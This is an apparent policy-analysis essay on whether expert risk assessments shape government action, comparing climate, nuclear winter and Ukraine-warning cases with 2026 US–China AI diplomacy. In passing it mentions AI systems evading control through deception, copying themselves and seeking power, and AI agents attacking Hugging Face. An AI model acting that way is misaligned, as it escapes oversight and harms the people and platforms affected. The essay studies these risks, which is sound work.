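The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grew partly out of the ozone talks. In 1987 Benedick recommended an official international body to assess climate science, because he thought its findings would be more credible than those of the small, largely self-selected group then advising governments. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental rules also liked the idea. They expected it to give governments more control over the science.

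The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change began work in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it afterwards, though it can insist on softer wording before approving it. The first report came out in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later.

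The US government accepted part of the climate science without changing its policy. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' emissions, in March 2001. His administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's conclusions, and the academy broadly confirmed them. In a speech that June, Bush cited the academy's view that human activity had caused much of the rise in greenhouse gases. But he stressed that nobody knew how much of the warming was natural, and he called the protocol fatally flawed. His objections included that it would harm the American economy and that it exempted China and India.

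Costs and vulnerability don't explain climate policy especially well either. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe a test by Ian Rowlands, who used the two factors to predict whether each of 24 countries would push for limits, resist them or stay passive. He was right about 11, and random guessing would get about 8. They also cite interviews by Yasuko Kawashima in five rich countries. Experts in four of them were worried about the ecological effects of warming, while those in the United States stressed the cost of cutting emissions. In Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence on harm or cost. British policy responded to pressure from the rest of the European Union.

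The IPCC has been most successful at narrowing the range of positions governments will take publicly on the physical science. Countries' emissions have depended on other factors, such as the price of solar power. That price fell by more than 80% in the 2010s, and countries that had resisted emissions limits for decades began building large amounts of solar, with no comparable change in the IPCC's assessment of the danger.

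### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter resembles AI catastrophe more closely than the other cases do, because the danger was global, had no precedent and was known only from models. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze the interiors of continents for months. Soviet modellers reached similar results. In 1985 a large study by an international committee of scientists warned that failed harvests might kill more people than the explosions. By 1986 better models predicted milder cooling, so scientists were lowering their estimates of the danger as serious arms talks began.

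Leaders on both sides said the finding had impressed them. In a February 1985 interview, President Reagan mentioned scientists' warnings of a nuclear winter and compared such a winter to the aftermath of a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader the following month, said in a 2000 interview that the American and Soviet models had been "a great stimulus" to act.

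There are good reasons to discount both statements. Reagan had declared in April 1982, before anyone had published the nuclear winter finding, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Gorbachev was speaking in retirement, more than a decade after the events, and may have preferred to credit science and conscience rather than an economy that could no longer afford the arms race. The US Defense Department examined the same research in 1985 and accepted that nuclear winter was possible, but concluded that existing policy was right and that the danger strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence.

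The treaties are better evidence than the interviews. Sagan had suggested that nuclear winter might begin with 500 to 2,000 warheads. A government that acted on this estimate would have tried to bring the total below that level. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles removed only a small part of the two arsenals, and the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons still allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Nuclear winter may have made both leaders more willing to negotiate, but it had no visible effect on the size of the cuts.

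### American warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

The side that issues an intelligence warning often can't show its evidence, a problem mostly absent from the scientific cases. In the autumn of 2021 American agencies concluded that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. President Biden shared this with the British, French and German leaders at the end of October, and his director of national intelligence briefed the NATO allies in November. Over the winter the United States also made an unusual amount of intelligence public.

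British agencies agreed with the American ones. The French and German governments could see the same troops on the border, but thought that Russia was probably trying to extract concessions. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that his country's services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin saw it too. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly played down the warnings until shortly before the attack, partly because he feared that panic would damage the economy.

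The allies had reasons to distrust American intelligence. The United States withheld some of its sources to protect them, and many Europeans remembered its false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Self-interest may also have played a part, since Germany got more than half of its imported gas from Russia. But France depended on Russian gas far less and reached the same conclusion, so self-interest doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Much of it came from different theories of how Putin made decisions, which more evidence of Russia's military buildup could not resolve.

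Even so, governments that thought an invasion unlikely helped to prepare a response. In December 2021 the G7 countries and the European Union warned Russia of "massive consequences" if it attacked, and officials spent the next weeks working out sanctions. The doubting governments risked little by making this threat because they did not expect to have to carry it out, much as a state with a low estimate of AI risk can accept a trigger clause it expects never to apply. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and the European Union adopted its main sanctions within days.

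The warnings therefore did more to prepare the allies to act than to convince them that an invasion was coming. That was enough for sanctions, which governments could impose after the invasion had proved the Americans right. A halt in AI development would have to begin while the evidence still left room for doubt about the risk.

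## Whether AI risk assessments have moved the United States, China and others

Governments now receive assessments of AI's dangers from two international bodies. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in August 2025. The United States has avoided close involvement with both. Yet in September 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, two weeks after its president called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

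### Who writes the assessments

The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report and provides its staff. About thirty governments, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, each nominate someone to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the expert writers decide what goes in.

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, gave no probability of catastrophe. It described experts as divided about losing control of AI within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it severe enough to justify attention. This is a fair summary of the disagreement, but a government can't use it to decide whether the risk is above its threshold, because an official who puts the risk at 1% and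 one who puts it at 20% could both find their view in it.

The second edition came out in February 2026. China, Britain and the European Union were among its backers. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine.

The General Assembly appoints the UN panel's 40 members from a list that the Secretary-General draws up after an open call. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Each year they summarise the evidence without recommending policies. They aren't required to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI, which are a large part of what the United States and China fear from each other.

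In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet published any findings, so the objection was to the panel itself. In the terms of the Harvard project on environmental assessments, the panel lacked legitimacy in Washington before anyone could judge its credibility.

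Neither body asks governments to approve its text line by line, as the climate panel does, so neither commits any government to its findings.

### Washington's statements on loss of control

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named "unintended issues of control" as one source of risk. They didn't say how likely such harm was or promise to limit development.

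Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that made companies report their largest training runs. Its definition of potentially dangerous models included those that could evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused to.

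Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was less dismissive than that speech. It called for research on controlling AI systems and for testing frontier models for national security risks. But it presented AI mainly as a race that the United States had to win.

On 14 September 2026 Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster", referring to the claim that "AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026, a report from the news agency AFP). He was therefore rejecting the possibility of losing control of AI, as well as the case for regulating it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

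If these posts express his real estimate, ordinary evidence would hardly change it. Someone who starts at 0.01% and sees an incident that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe would move to only 0.03%. But the posts may understate what he believes, since a leader who wants American companies to keep developing AI has a reason to sound unworried.

His own administration acted on a different assumption six days later, on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports that they agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Bessent wanted the two countries to reach a common understanding of the main AI risks, and the first he listed was AI agents running out of control.

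The bargaining models discussed earlier assume that each state has a single estimate of catastrophe risk. But in September 2026 the American president publicly treated the risk as zero while his chief negotiator prepared for a version of it. The estimate that matters to a foreign government may be that of whichever official is in charge of the subject at the time.

### Beijing's statements, and Europe's

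China's language has changed much less. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, called for AI that always remains under human control. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a more specific safety framework, which listed possible future risks including AI that acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from people.

President Xi Jinping used the 2023 wording again in Washington on 24 September 2026. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him saying that AI development should be "always under human control". He repeated the phrase in Shenzhen in November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

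The phrase is older than both assessment bodies, so neither can have caused it. It also reveals little about how likely China thinks a loss of control is, because a government could want human control of AI whether it puts the chance of losing control at 0.1% or 50%. The 2024 framework is better evidence that Chinese officials take the possibility seriously, but it gives no probability either.

The best evidence of experts' influence comes from Europe. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, which fits Haas's account of how specialists gain influence. The code requires companies to manage the risk without requiring European governments to agree on its size.

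### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reason

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how people who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on what to do in a particular case. For example, people may want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to animals, because the species might be useful, or for religious reasons. They can pass the same law without settling which reason is right. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI, arguing that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about more distant ones could support many of the same policies.

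Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle, such as free speech, but disagree about which cases it covers. Governments can easily sign an agreement that "AI must remain under human control", for example, but may still disagree about what that covers. They can also agree on a concrete measure, such as an emergency telephone line, while wanting it for different reasons.

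The running example shows why states can agree more easily on measures that require little sacrifice. In the example, a catastrophe lowers a state's payoff by 200. A warning channel that removed a twentieth of the danger would be worth 2 to the state that puts the risk at 20%, and 0.1 to the state that puts it at 1%. If the channel takes less than 0.1 from each state's payoff, both want it. A halt takes 5, which is still too much for the state that puts the risk at 1%.

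### How the two governments came back to the table

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the mismatch arose because Beijing saw the talks mostly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, which saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

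In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need to agree about AI takeover to do this, because neither wanted a machine to launch a nuclear weapon by mistake.

The talks lapsed when Trump returned to office and resumed in May 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that month. Officials said Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed both governments. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

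### What the Washington summit produced

The United States and China had held one round of their AI dialogue by the time Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the round took place within the regular trade consultations.

According to the White House fact sheet on the summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two steps. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but Xinhua's announcement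 called it artificial intelligence.

Neither step limits what either country may build. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

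These gaps made the channel easier to accept. Unlike a trigger clause, it only requires governments to be willing to call, and each can decide later which events warrant a call. But the gaps also make the channel less useful, because a government that sees a model's attempt to copy itself as an ordinary software fault won't report it, even though its rival might consider it a major warning.

### Whether the November round took place

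In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is uncertain whether officials held the promised round of talks. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting mentions no separate session, and neither does the report of Bessent's interview the next day. The White House may have been referring to the leaders' own conversation, which is how the Korea Times interpreted the fact sheet in September.

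Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation. The two leaders' agreement is a clear example of Sunstein's abstract kind, since they accepted a principle without defining what it required.

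Bessent described a more definite understanding about weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he says the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations. Most military uses of AI are probably covered only by the first wording. For example, the second might allow a drone to choose its own target in a small skirmish.

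He cited no joint text. Xinhua reported that Xi called for AI to stay under human control in general, but its account doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. For now, the main evidence for the understanding is the American account of a private conversation.

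Even a firm promise of this kind would not restrain the development of AI, because it concerns how armed forces use the technology. A general who thinks AI takeover is absurd still has good reasons to want such a promise, such as avoiding an accidental war and keeping command of the troops. Three days before the leaders met, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

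### Calls to slow down, and an accord without a speed limit

The strongest demands for restraint in 2026 came from inside the AI industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies issued *Pacing the frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown. He also wanted outside audits and coordinated international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he was slowing his company's development too, and that competition among American companies could not justify recklessness.

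A statement with so many signatures is an agreement among people with different reasons for signing. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 2% and thinks a slower pace would do little harm. However, the signatories could not bind other companies, let alone foreign ones. Amodei acknowledged that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which he considered a serious risk to national security.

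The American government has let AI companies set the pace of development. Bessent said in September that AI laboratories were free to slow down whenever they liked. The White House accord of 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, sets no limit on the speed of development. Officials who share the president's view of AI takeover can consistently support such an accord, and those who fear takeover can treat it as a first step.

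The table lists possible reasons for each kind of government to take each step. These are not always the reasons officials gave.

| Step | Reason for a government that fears AI takeover | Reason for a government that dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Puts catastrophe on the agenda | Gives it a say in later rules |
| Dialogue, 2026 | A chance to persuade its rival | Calmer relations, and a look at its rival's methods |
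| Incident channel, September 2026 | Early warning of a model that escapes control | Fewer misunderstandings over cyberattacks |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Keeps weapons out of an AI system's hands | Avoids accidental war |
| A halt or cap, not agreed | Removes much of the danger | None, unless it fears its rival or gets something in return |

None of the steps that the governments took required them to have similar estimates of catastrophe risk. Only the step in the last row, which they did not take, would have required that, and even then a payment or a credible threat might have worked instead.

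### Assessments, incidents, lobbying and public opinion

The order of events makes it less likely that the assessments caused the change in Washington. In February 2026 the American government declined to back one and voted against the other. By May its officials were exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, citing Mythos as the reason. A new model that officials could see at work seems to have influenced them more than two international bodies did. The assessments may still have had an indirect effect, for example by teaching officials what to look for in such a model, but no public statement shows this.

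Someone who fears an AI takeover could see the 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, as an early example of AI escaping control. Bessent instead treated it as corporate negligence, blaming OpenAI's management and saying that the laboratories had to answer for what they built. The incident could therefore strengthen the case for a hotline without raising his estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

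Lobbying had mixed effects. Amodei's appeal in September drew a public attack from Trump and seems, in the short run, to have hardened the president's stated position. During the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats. The two countries agreed to a similar hotline, but Bessent and He had already settled on it the weekend before, and officials had discussed the idea in May. Companies also supplied arguments against restraint. ABC News reports that executives who warned of catastrophe cited competition with China as a main reason to keep developing AI.

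Public concern was growing before the summit, according to the same report, and may help explain why the White House publicised the dialogue. It explains the policy less well, because Trump responded by dismissing what people were worried about as a hoax, and Xi doesn't face competitive elections.

The trade relationship offers a stronger alternative to all of these explanations. The first session on AI was part of trade consultations, and the September summit also produced plans to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and for China to buy American coal. Either government could have accepted a dialogue on AI that required little of it to keep the wider relationship steady. If so, the dialogue could fade when relations worsen, even if the danger from AI has grown.

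A government would most clearly show that it had raised its estimate of catastrophe risk by offering to give up something valuable, such as a planned training run, if its rival did the same. Neither the United States nor China has offered this. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. By her account, what each government thinks it would lose by slowing down is as much of an obstacle as how likely it thinks disaster is.

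In the long run, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could matter more than the hotline, because a trigger clause needs a test that both governments accept. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
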